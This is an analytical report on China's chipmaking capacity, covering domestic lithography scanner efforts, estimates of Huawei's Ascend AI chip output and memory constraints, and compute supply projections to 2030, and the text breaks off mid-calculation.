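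A younger company, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster. It belongs to a group of firms around the toolmaker SiCarrier, which has close ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner and hoped to use it in production from 2027. The newspaper compared the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2008 model. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025.

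In July 2026 The Information reported that a Chinese company had begun producing immersion scanners in quantity, and ASML's shares fell more than 7%. Reuters identified the company the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned firm that had taken over engineering teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

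ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that the first machines are for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered five by 30 July, which would mean it had already met its target for the year. The factories are using them for trials, not volume production.

Huawei coordinates much of this work. It invests in suppliers and helps them get their machines into factories, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, said that a prototype achieves nothing on its own, because thousands of suppliers and customers have to work together. Huawei is also testing the Yuliangsheng scanner on its own production lines.

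The scanners rely on imported parts. Yuliangsheng's scanner uses projection lenses from ZEISS, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If so, the lenses probably came from used ASML machines or intermediaries, and neither source could easily supply hundreds of scanners. Many other critical parts come from Japan. Tom's Hardware attributes the low output planned for 2026 to delays at suppliers. Further export controls could cut off the imported parts.

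Nobody outside the project has published the scanner's speed or overlay. Reports that it can print "28 nm" in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multi-patterning use node names, which are a poor guide to either. The only official Chinese overlay figure is for a different machine, an older type of dry scanner that the government ordered from SMEE in December 2025. Its specification allows 15 nm, compared with 2.5 nm or better for ASML's current immersion scanners. A cut in N+3's finest wiring can shift by only about 8 nm, so a 15 nm overlay would be too large, though the new immersion machine is presumably much better.

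Even slow scanners could be useful. Twenty of the slowest type in the table would add 730,000 passes a month, enough for about 14,600 more wafers a month at 50 passes each. A factory could use them for its less demanding immersion layers and keep its ASML scanners for the finest layers. But layers printed on different scanners still have to line up, which is harder because each lens distorts the image slightly differently. According to HotHardware, the domestic machines may be better suited to memory and support chips than to processors.

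Orders alone will be weak evidence that the scanners work well. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers since the end of 2025. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and CXMT have also kept testing domestic tools that significantly lowered their yields. Measurements from a production line, or chips made on one, would be much stronger evidence.

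### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed China's secret EUV machine in December 2025, citing two people with knowledge of the project. A team that included former ASML engineers completed the prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The team made it many times larger than ASML's machines to get more power, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor. When the article appeared, the machine had produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

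It isn't clear exactly how the prototype makes its light. Reuters mentions lasers hitting molten tin 50,000 times a second, but that passage may describe ASML's machines. Tom's Hardware identifies two Chinese teams working on light sources:

- A team under Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light sources, hits tin with a solid-state laser. It converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.
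- A team under Zhao Yongpeng at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses a laser and an electric discharge together to create the plasma. Its source produces about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines.

A less efficient source needs a more powerful laser. Producing 600 watts of EUV light takes about 11 kilowatts of laser power at 5.5% efficiency and about 17.5 kilowatts at 3.42%. Lower output also slows the machine. With the same resist and optics, a 100-watt source would take six times as long as a 600-watt source to expose a wafer.

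The optics may be the harder problem. The team has struggled to obtain mirrors as good as those from ZEISS, according to Reuters, although a research institute in Changchun made enough progress for the prototype to start working. EUV mirrors absorb much of the light, and the losses compound. Ten mirrors in a row pass on 2.8% of the light if each reflects 70%, but only 1.3% if each reflects 65%, so a small drop in each mirror's reflectivity cuts the light reaching the wafer by about half.

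The team took components from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the buyer's identity. It also used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components, and get a bonus when they succeed. This is a sensible way to learn how the machines work, but making dozens of them requires suppliers of new parts.

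The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date is a forecast of mass production. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed only in 2019.

Reports since then show little visible progress. Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged that China still relied on DUV while research on EUV continued, according to ChinaTechNews's *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Yu was promoting chips made with LogicFolding, so Huawei had a reason to mention the lack of EUV, but his statement is consistent with the other known evidence.

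The Shenzhen prototype is easy to confuse with a machine described in Chinese media in March 2025. Those reports claimed that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine in 2025 and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this. In *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, written for TechInsights, Hutcheson (2025) concluded that the excitement was about only a light source, which used electric discharges and was one-twentieth as powerful as Western ones.

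The prototype existed by then, so the rumours may have been connected to it, but a machine that only produces light is very different from one in trial production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that rumours of Chinese lithography advances, including 5 nm capability, have circulated for years and proved false. The Reuters report deserves more trust because it drew on several people familiar with the work, who described the machine's failings as well as its successes.

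### When the machines might be ready

Forecasts of China's progress differ by a decade or more, partly because they predict different achievements. The AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026 and cites another by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. TrendForce reports a third, by the bank UBS.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project, 2025 | None | Working chips from the prototype by 2030 |
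| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in 2028 to 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm chips at commercial scale in 2032 to 2038 | 5 nm chips at commercial scale in 2037 to 2044 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Aishengna could produce scanners in volume by 2030, and SMIC could still need several more years to make 7 nm chips with them at a reasonable yield. The AI Futures Project's forecast already took account of the Yuliangsheng prototype and its 2027 target. The forecast was a month old when ChinaTechNews presented the first deliveries as an embarrassment for the project, but five scanners on trial are still far from commercial 7 nm production.

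The AI Futures Project based its dates on ASML's history, using two methods. The first compares whole industries. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, 30 years after Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. TSMC's 7 nm production also came 27 years after ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991, and adding 27 years to SMEE's first in 2011 gives 2038. The second method compares products. The group judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as advanced as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML had a scanner suited to 7 nm chips eight years later, and TSMC began volume production three years after that. The same intervals would put a comparable Chinese scanner in 2033 and volume production in 2036.

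For EUV, the group counted 23 years from the start of commercial development in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts as a serious start, so the same interval would put comparable Chinese production in 2038 or 2044. Matching the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 instead gives 2037 to 2039.

The DUV dates based on ASML's history are probably too late. No chipmaker was ready to make 7 nm chips in 2009, so the difficulty of building the scanners explains only part of the wait until 2018. SMIC already has a 7 nm process and could use such scanners immediately. Chinese engineers also know which designs worked. For example, they can skip xenon, which ASML tried in its EUV light source before settling on tin. The state is spending heavily, and former ASML employees and stolen secrets can save more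 time. The AI Futures Project itself lists most of these advantages, and adds that AI could help with simulations and with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine.

The argument for later dates is that many difficult components have to work at once. Tom's Hardware's 2025 article *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* argued that China would have no domestic scanner for 7 nm chips for at least ten years. An immersion scanner has to keep a film of water about a millimetre thick free of bubbles while it flows at up to a metre per second. Its stages have to move the wafer and the mask at high speed with sub-nanometre accuracy, and its lens surfaces have to be smooth to less than a nanometre. A modern ASML scanner has more than 100,000 parts, and knowing how the finished machine works doesn't provide suppliers who can make them.

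Chinese suppliers provide less than 1% of the resist for the main types of DUV lithography, according to the AI Futures Project, so a Chinese scanner would still depend on imports. Factories also have to spend time and wafers finding the scanner's faults, and until recently few were willing to when they could use an ASML machine instead.

UBS and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how fast China can catch up. UBS compares China's present capabilities to ASML's in about 2004, earlier than the AI Futures Project's 2007, yet it expects high-volume DUV production sooner. According to TrendForce, UBS points to a surge in Chinese patents, especially for light sources and lasers. Patents are weak evidence for UBS's forecast because they don't show whether a machine runs reliably. The trials at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are better evidence, since the AI Futures Project considers adoption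 by chipmakers one of the most valuable signs of progress.

The earlier DUV dates look more believable than the earlier EUV dates because a factory can start using a mediocre immersion scanner on easy layers and improve it there while ASML scanners handle the other layers. But it has no other working EUV machine to fall back on while it improves a Chinese one. Even with EUV, China would need immersion scanners for most layers.

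## Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 and 2026: forecasts and results

SMIC and TSMC made the logic dies for Huawei's 2025 and 2026 AI chips with ASML scanners, not the Chinese ones now being tested. By the best available estimates, Huawei shipped about 800,000 of these chips in 2025 and will probably ship 1.2 to 1.5 million in 2026. Yet in June 2025 a US official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Some of the gap may come from differences in what was counted. The rest comes from disagreement about how much silicon and memory Huawei could get.

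### Forecasts for 2025

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the low figure at a House hearing on 12 June 2025. He put Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, and warned against taking comfort from the number.

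Kessler's statement was about how many chips Huawei could make. Zafar, in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, reports that a congressman had asked Kessler to clarify this because the Commerce Secretary had used the same number earlier. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, gave 200,000 as the number of AI chips that China as a whole would make.

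Other forecasts were higher. McGuire gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascend chips for the year, up from 507,000 in 2024. Their forecast included 653,000 of the newer 910C. They called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

McGuire, however, reports SemiAnalysis' 2025 forecast as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. This may be a mix-up with another figure in the same research, the 250,000 to 300,000 chips that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026. McGuire's deliberately aggressive scenario of 800,000 chips for 2025 turned out to be about right, though McGuire described it as double the highest public estimate.

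The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips among the roughly 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 that year.

| Period | Origin of the figure | What it counts | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | Chips shipped | 507,000 |
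| 2025 | Kessler, June 2025 | Production capacity | 200,000 or fewer |
| 2025 | Unnamed sources cited by McGuire | Planned production | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Chips with TSMC or SMIC dies | 805,000 |
| 2025 | IDC | Shipments in China | 812,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | Chips produced | 800,000 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | Chips that Chinese HBM could support | 250,000 to 300,000 |
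| 2026 | McGuire | Middle and high scenarios | 1 million and 2 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Chips produced, median estimate | 1.5 million |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | Shipments in China | 572,000 |

### What each figure counts

The total of about 800,000 includes chips made with TSMC dies from Huawei's stockpile. Kessler may have meant only the chips Huawei could make with dies made in China, though he didn't say so. In that case both numbers could be correct. By Patel and colleagues' breakdown, the 2025 chips contained about 1.46 million logic dies, two in each of 653,000 910Cs and one in each of about 152,000 910Bs. If SMIC had supplied the dies for 200,000 of the 910Cs, the other chips would have needed just over a million TSMC dies. Huawei had enough, with about 2.9 million to use over two years.

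The stockpile could have covered every Ascend chip from 2024 and 2025, so we can infer very little from the 2025 total about how many working dies SMIC made.

Estimates of how many dies SMIC made in 2025 differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. McGuire reads the same forecast as 1.5 million dies in total. The narrow reading of Kessler's figure implies about 400,000. The early teardowns found only TSMC dies, which fits a low number better, but they covered too few chips to settle the question.

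It also matters whether a figure counts dies made, chips finished or chips shipped. Patel and colleagues expected many of SMIC's dies to sit in storage in 2025 for lack of memory. The number of dies would then be well above the number of chips, even after allowing for two dies per 910C.

Estimates also differ in which products they count. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million "high-end" AI accelerators for cloud computing in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese accelerators of all kinds that year. Huawei's 812,000 would be 90% of the smaller total and 49% of the larger one.

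Huawei does not report how many Ascend chips it sells, and nobody has published an audited count. It is reassuring that the three estimates are all near 800,000, but they are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for Huawei's memory stockpile from SemiAnalysis. IDC's count is the best check on the other two, though it covers only shipments and can't show where the dies came from.

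### How high-bandwidth memory is built

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that memory, and no longer SMIC, was what limited Huawei's output. HBM consists of ordinary DRAM dies in an unusual arrangement, and most of the difficulty is in the stacking:

1. The memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to make vertical connections.
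2. It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds the back away until the silicon is only tens of micrometres thick and the copper comes through.
3. It cuts the wafer into dies and stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, with tiny solder bumps joining each die to the next.
4. A packaging company puts the finished stacks beside the logic dies on an interposer, which connects them with thousands of short wires.

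HBM is fast because many wires connect it to the processor. An ordinary memory chip sits further away on a circuit board and has far fewer of these connections.

Taller stacks are more likely to fail. If each die has a 97% chance of surviving thinning and bonding, 78% of 8-die stacks will work but only 69% of 12-die stacks. A failed stack usually wastes all the good dies in it. Packaging is riskier still, because one bad joint can waste several stacks and two logic dies.

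A factory can make the DRAM dies without EUV. A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, and billions of identical cells form a regular grid of long parallel lines. Self-aligned double and quadruple patterning make such lines well. Spare rows and columns also let a die work despite defects that would ruin a logic circuit. Micron was selling HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, before it used EUV for any of its memory. EUV saves steps in the newest DRAM processes, so lacking it will be a bigger disadvantage for China's memory makers as they shrink their cells.

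CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, already sells DDR5, the current standard for computers and servers. Patel and colleagues estimated that in 2025 it was a couple of years behind SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and could produce just over 250,000 wafers a month. It could not yet turn ordinary DRAM lines into HBM lines because it had not installed the necessary tools. Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best, and that CXMT is probably mass-producing stacks of 8 dies but not yet 12.

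Export controls have slowed this conversion less than they might have. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected the United States to blacklist it. They say it could also still buy advanced equipment for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. The best machines for bonding the dies are restricted, but older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building stacking lines, so controls on CXMT alone would leave them free to do the stacking.

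### The foreign stockpile

Until CXMT could supply HBM in quantity, Huawei depended on China's stockpile of roughly 13 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI estimates what was left of them at the start of 2026:

- If each stack holds 16 gigabytes (GB) and Huawei got 80% of them, it had about 166 million GB.
- In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Those chips contain 97 million GB. If one package in five failed, they used up about 122 million GB.
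- The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, allowing for the same losses in packaging.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shares. The remainder would support 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stacks, but about 410,000 if it got 90%.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips for memory that Huawei smuggled in during 2025, which would have let it save some of the stockpile. To estimate the smuggling, the group looked at the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two companies accused of taking part, and treated everything above their usual revenue as HBM sales at $15 per GB. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. A company's revenue can jump for many reasons, and smugglers may have used routes that don't show up in these accounts. Patel and colleagues believed that the route through CoAsia and Faraday had closed by September 2025.

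### CXMT's planned increase

SemiAnalysis projects that CXMT's wafer starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures. The 2026 figure is about 9% of CXMT's DRAM wafers.

These are year-end rates, so a full year's output is much lower than twelve months at those rates would give. Epoch AI also allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026. If the rate rises evenly during 2026, that comes to roughly 100,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 for twelve months at 30,000 a month. In Epoch AI's model, these two adjustments cut Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

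The group assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, plus everything from XMC, a smaller company that makes a tenth as much. That would be enough for about 240,000 chips with four stacks each. With 8 dies in a stack, those chips contain 7.7 million memory dies, or about 90 for each wafer that goes to Huawei. A DRAM wafer has room for several hundred dies, so the estimate implies that CXMT and its packaging partners lose most of them. Yields this low are believable for a first year of production, and CXMT could greatly increase its output by improving them, without starting more wafers.

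Patel and colleagues had forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 requires only about half as many stacks, despite being close to that range, because each 910C needs eight.

### How scarcity shaped the Ascend 950

Huawei designed its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, around both shortages. Its smaller logic dies make better use of SMIC's wafers. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the middle of the estimates for SMIC's N+2 process, about 39% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 57% of the 950's 400 mm² dies. A wafer would supply enough working dies for about 16 of the 910C or 40 of the 950. Each 950 has a little under two-thirds of a 910C's computing power in H100-equivalents, so a wafer of 950 dies would provide about 60% more computing power than a wafer of 910C dies. The gain would be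 smaller if N+3, the process that Epoch AI expects the 950 to use, has more defects than N+2.

McGuire notes that the 950 is less powerful than the 910C and suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make good chips in China. But computing power fell roughly in proportion to silicon area, so the smaller dies can explain most of the drop. Huawei also used some of the area for circuits that make the chip easier to program for developers used to Nvidia's chips. McGuire infers more broadly that TSMC may have made most of the 910B and 910C dies, which is consistent with Huawei shrinking its dies once it had to rely on SMIC.

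To save HBM, Huawei split the 950 into two products with the same logic dies. The 950DT has either 96 or 144 GB of HBM and moves 4 terabytes (TB) per second. The 950PR has 128 GB of a slower memory and moves 1.6 TB per second, half as much as the 910C. Huawei has not said what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI thinks it is probably similar to the LPDDR used in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large amounts, partly because what is said to be a photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

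The two products suit different stages of running a language model. In the prefill stage, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does many calculations with each piece of data it fetches. In the decode stage, it produces the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time and must fetch the model's weights again for each one. A chip holding 80 GB of weights can read them 20 times a second at 1.6 TB per second, or 50 times at 4 TB per second, which limits how fast each user's answer can appear. Slow memory is therefore much less of a handicap for prefill, the stage Huawei sells the 950PR for.

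The split also suited CXMT's schedule. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when there was hardly any Chinese HBM, and planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter. The 96 GB version probably has four 8-die stacks, which CXMT can make, while the 144 GB version needs 12-die stacks.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will make about 990,000 without any foreign memory, and three-quarters of those will have no HBM. Their HBM forecast may have been sound, but they underestimated what Huawei could sell without HBM.

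### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI reached its median estimate of 1.5 million chips by adding up four sources of memory. The H100-equivalents in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
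| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Only the last three rows come from a model of the HBM supply. The 750,000 figure is a shipping plan that Tom's Hardware reported. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but the match is weaker support than it seems because half of the total is itself a reported company plan.

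If a 910B has half the computing power of a 910C, the 2025 chips were equivalent to about 580,000 H100s. Output in 2026 would then rise by almost 90% in chips but only about 50% in computing power. Chips that use foreign memory would still provide more than two-fifths of the 2026 total, and Huawei can't count on that supply again once the stockpile runs out.

In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or 1 to 2% of US production. Epoch AI's estimate is two to four times as high, at a little under 4% of Nvidia's output.

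### Results so far

IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 are the first real test of these forecasts. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators, 28% of the Chinese market, according to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier to 678,000, or 34% of the market.

To reach 1.5 million chips in 2026, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That is possible, since its sales also rose during 2025. IDC gives "more than 300,000" for the first half of 2025. If the true number was close to 300,000 and 2026 follows the same pattern, the 2026 total will be about 1.5 million. If it was nearer 400,000, the total will be about 1.2 million. The total also depends heavily on the 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter, so a short delay would push many of those chips into 2027.

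Supply, not demand, seems to limit Huawei's sales. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply couldn't keep up.

Eric Xu of Huawei said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which cites The Register. IDC's figures put Nvidia about 100,000 chips ahead in the first half of the year, though Huawei may have overtaken it over the summer. Xu said that reliable data on Nvidia's share were hard to get, and Huawei has an obvious interest in making the claim.

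### Memory or logic wafers?

Several reports from 2026 attribute the lack of Chinese AI chips to a shortage of SMIC's wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Wafer supply could limit output more than design ability does and still limit it less than memory does, so this doesn't directly contradict Epoch AI. But if 15 companies are competing for SMIC's wafers, SMIC is unlikely to have many to spare.

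The argument that memory limits Huawei's output starts from SMIC's estimated capacity. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate for SMIC's processes of 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's AI chips need only a small part of that. If half of the 950's dies and 40% of the 910C's dies work, and one package in five fails, the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 72,000 wafers over the year, or 6,000 a month. Even at half those yields, they would take 12,000 a month, about a fifth of the estimated capacity for 2026.

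Patel and colleagues made a similar argument, saying that at most 20,000 wafers a month could supply "millions" of Ascend dies a month. That is too high, because 20,000 wafers can fit only about 1.6 million dies the size of the 910C's, before losses to defects. Their conclusion still holds, because at a 40% yield those wafers would supply dies for almost 4 million 910Cs a year.

They also noted that in trade talks with the United States, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for lithography tools or access to TSMC. This supports the view that memory was the more urgent problem in 2025, although negotiators may also ask for what they think they can get.

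SMIC's advanced wafers also go to phone processors and other companies' AI chips. If Huawei sells 40 million phones a year with SMIC processors, those processors need about 10,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC has favoured phone processors because small dies make better business sense when yields are poor. Other Chinese designers shipped about 840,000 AI accelerators in 2025, some using dies made abroad. All this demand would still leave part of a 60,000-wafer capacity unused. Either SMIC is making far fewer good wafers than the estimates suggest, or the shortage affects particular processes and customers.

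*华为43%，寒武11%*, an essay by an outside contributor to TMTPost, gives the most detailed account of a wafer shortage. It reports that SMIC is targeting 70,000 N+2 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which is higher than Patel and colleagues' figure of 60,000 for all of SMIC's advanced processes. According to the essay, SMIC can supply 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while Chinese companies want 4.2 million. It also reports that Huawei has secured 43% of the N+2 capacity under a five-year contract, and that Cambricon, the next largest customer, has 9 to 11%.

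The essay's figures are inconsistent. It gives Huawei 15,000 wafers a month and Cambricon 3,000 to 4,000, which match its stated shares only if the total is about 35,000, half the 70,000 it gives. Making 2.6 million AI chips would also use far less than the full capacity. At 70,000 wafers a month, that is only three chips per wafer, while a wafer with a 50% yield should supply dies for about 20 chips as large as the 910C. The essay gives few sources, so its 70,000 is not a reliable revision of the earlier estimate. If SMIC actually runs closer to 35,000, it would have much less spare capacity than Patel and colleagues assumed.

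Capacity figures have overstated production before, as the count of SMIC's scanners did in late 2024. The totals also combine different processes. The 950 probably uses N+3, and nobody has published a capacity figure for N+3 alone. Designers that use N+2 can't simply take over SMIC's N+3 capacity, or vice versa.

Huawei may be able to avoid some of these limits with its own factories. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cited reports that factories they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. There is no sign yet that this has happened.

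A shortage of HBM can't explain why Huawei planned to ship only 750,000 units of the 950PR, since the chip needs no HBM and Huawei can't meet demand. Something else must be limiting that half of the output. A shortage of N+3 wafers is an obvious possibility, but the cause could also be packaging, the supply of the slower memory the 950PR uses, or customers who want the faster 950DT and won't accept a 950PR instead. Epoch AI accepts that logic or packaging might run short before HBM does, in which case its projections based on Chinese HBM would be upper limits.

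Both explanations may be right for different companies. Huawei has first claim on SMIC's wafers, so it can run out of HBM while it still has logic dies in storage. A smaller designer that gets wafers only after larger customers may have no logic dies to pair with memory.

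## Projecting compute supply to 2030

If memory limits Huawei's output, a better yield at SMIC won't produce any more AI chips. If logic wafers are the limit, extra memory will sit in storage. A forecast therefore has to start with whichever runs out first:

annual computing power = (the smaller of logic-limited chips and memory-limited chips) × computing power per chip

Epoch AI published a detailed forecast of compute supply in September 2026. It assumed that HBM would limit chip production through 2028, estimated how many chips the available memory could support, and multiplied that number by the speed of each chip. In the forecast, Huawei stays far behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade, even if China's memory industry grows very quickly.

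### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has on average nearly seven times the computing power.

| Year | What the figure covers | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
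|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All Ascend chips | 880,000 | Under 4% of 23 million |
| 2026 | Only chips with Chinese HBM | About 120,000 | About 0.5% of 23 million |
| 2028 | Only chips with Chinese HBM | About 1 million | About 1% of nearly 100 million |
| 2030 | Optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Output of chips with Chinese HBM rises about eightfold from 2026 to 2028. The totals of 880,000 for 2026 and 1 million for 2028 don't show this growth because most of the 2026 total comes from chips with foreign HBM or with the slower memory of the 950PR, and the 2028 total excludes both.

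The 2028 figure could also be too low, because Huawei might keep selling chips with slower memory. Epoch AI leaves them out because Huawei's roadmap shows no plan for them. If Huawei sold 750,000 of them in 2028, the same number it planned to sell in 2026, and each was as fast as the Ascend 960, they would add about 750,000 H100e. That would nearly double Huawei's total but still leave it below 2% of Nvidia's.

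The 2030 range comes from a much rougher calculation. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications, and that each will have 384 GB of memory and eight times the 950's speed in 4-bit arithmetic. If its 8-bit speed rises by the same factor, each chip counts as about four H100e, so the range corresponds to 3 to 4.5 million chips.

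### Memory and computing power per gigabyte

Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to shrink from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. The lead is the product of two ratios, one for usable memory and one for the computing power that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

The memory gap narrows so quickly because CXMT is starting from almost nothing. If its wafer starts for HBM rise evenly between the year-end figures Epoch AI uses, chips finished in 2028 will contain memory from about 725,000 wafers, seven times as many as in 2026. Epoch AI also expects CXMT to lose a smaller share of its output to defects. Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, but Nvidia's share of the world's HBM also falls, from 52% to 44%.

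The other gap widens because Nvidia plans chips that do much more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Its B300 has 288 GB and performs 47 trillion 4-bit operations per second per gigabyte. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip in 2028, will have 256 GB and perform 148 trillion per gigabyte. Early reports gave the Rubin Ultra 1,000 GB, but Nvidia is now considering as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce and expensive.

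The ninefold gap with Huawei therefore depends partly on how Nvidia configures the Rubin Ultra. If the chip had 1,000 GB of memory and twice the speed of its predecessor, Rubin, it would perform only about 70 trillion operations per gigabyte. That would roughly halve the gap and reduce Nvidia's total lead in 2028 from about 100 times to about 50 times.

Huawei could also pair less memory with each unit of computing power. But that would require more logic silicon per chip, so SMIC's wafer output could become the limit.

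### How much logic SMIC could supply

Epoch AI's forecast doesn't calculate the logic limit, but a rough version is easy to work out. For a wafer of diameter d and dies of area A, a common approximation is

dies per wafer = π × (d/2)² / A − π × d / √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the round edge. A 300 mm wafer fits about 143 dies of 400 mm², the size of the Ascend 950's dies.

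As an illustration, suppose SMIC starts 60,000 advanced wafers a month, the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2026, and uses all of them for the 950. Each chip needs two dies. If 35% of the dies work, the annual output is

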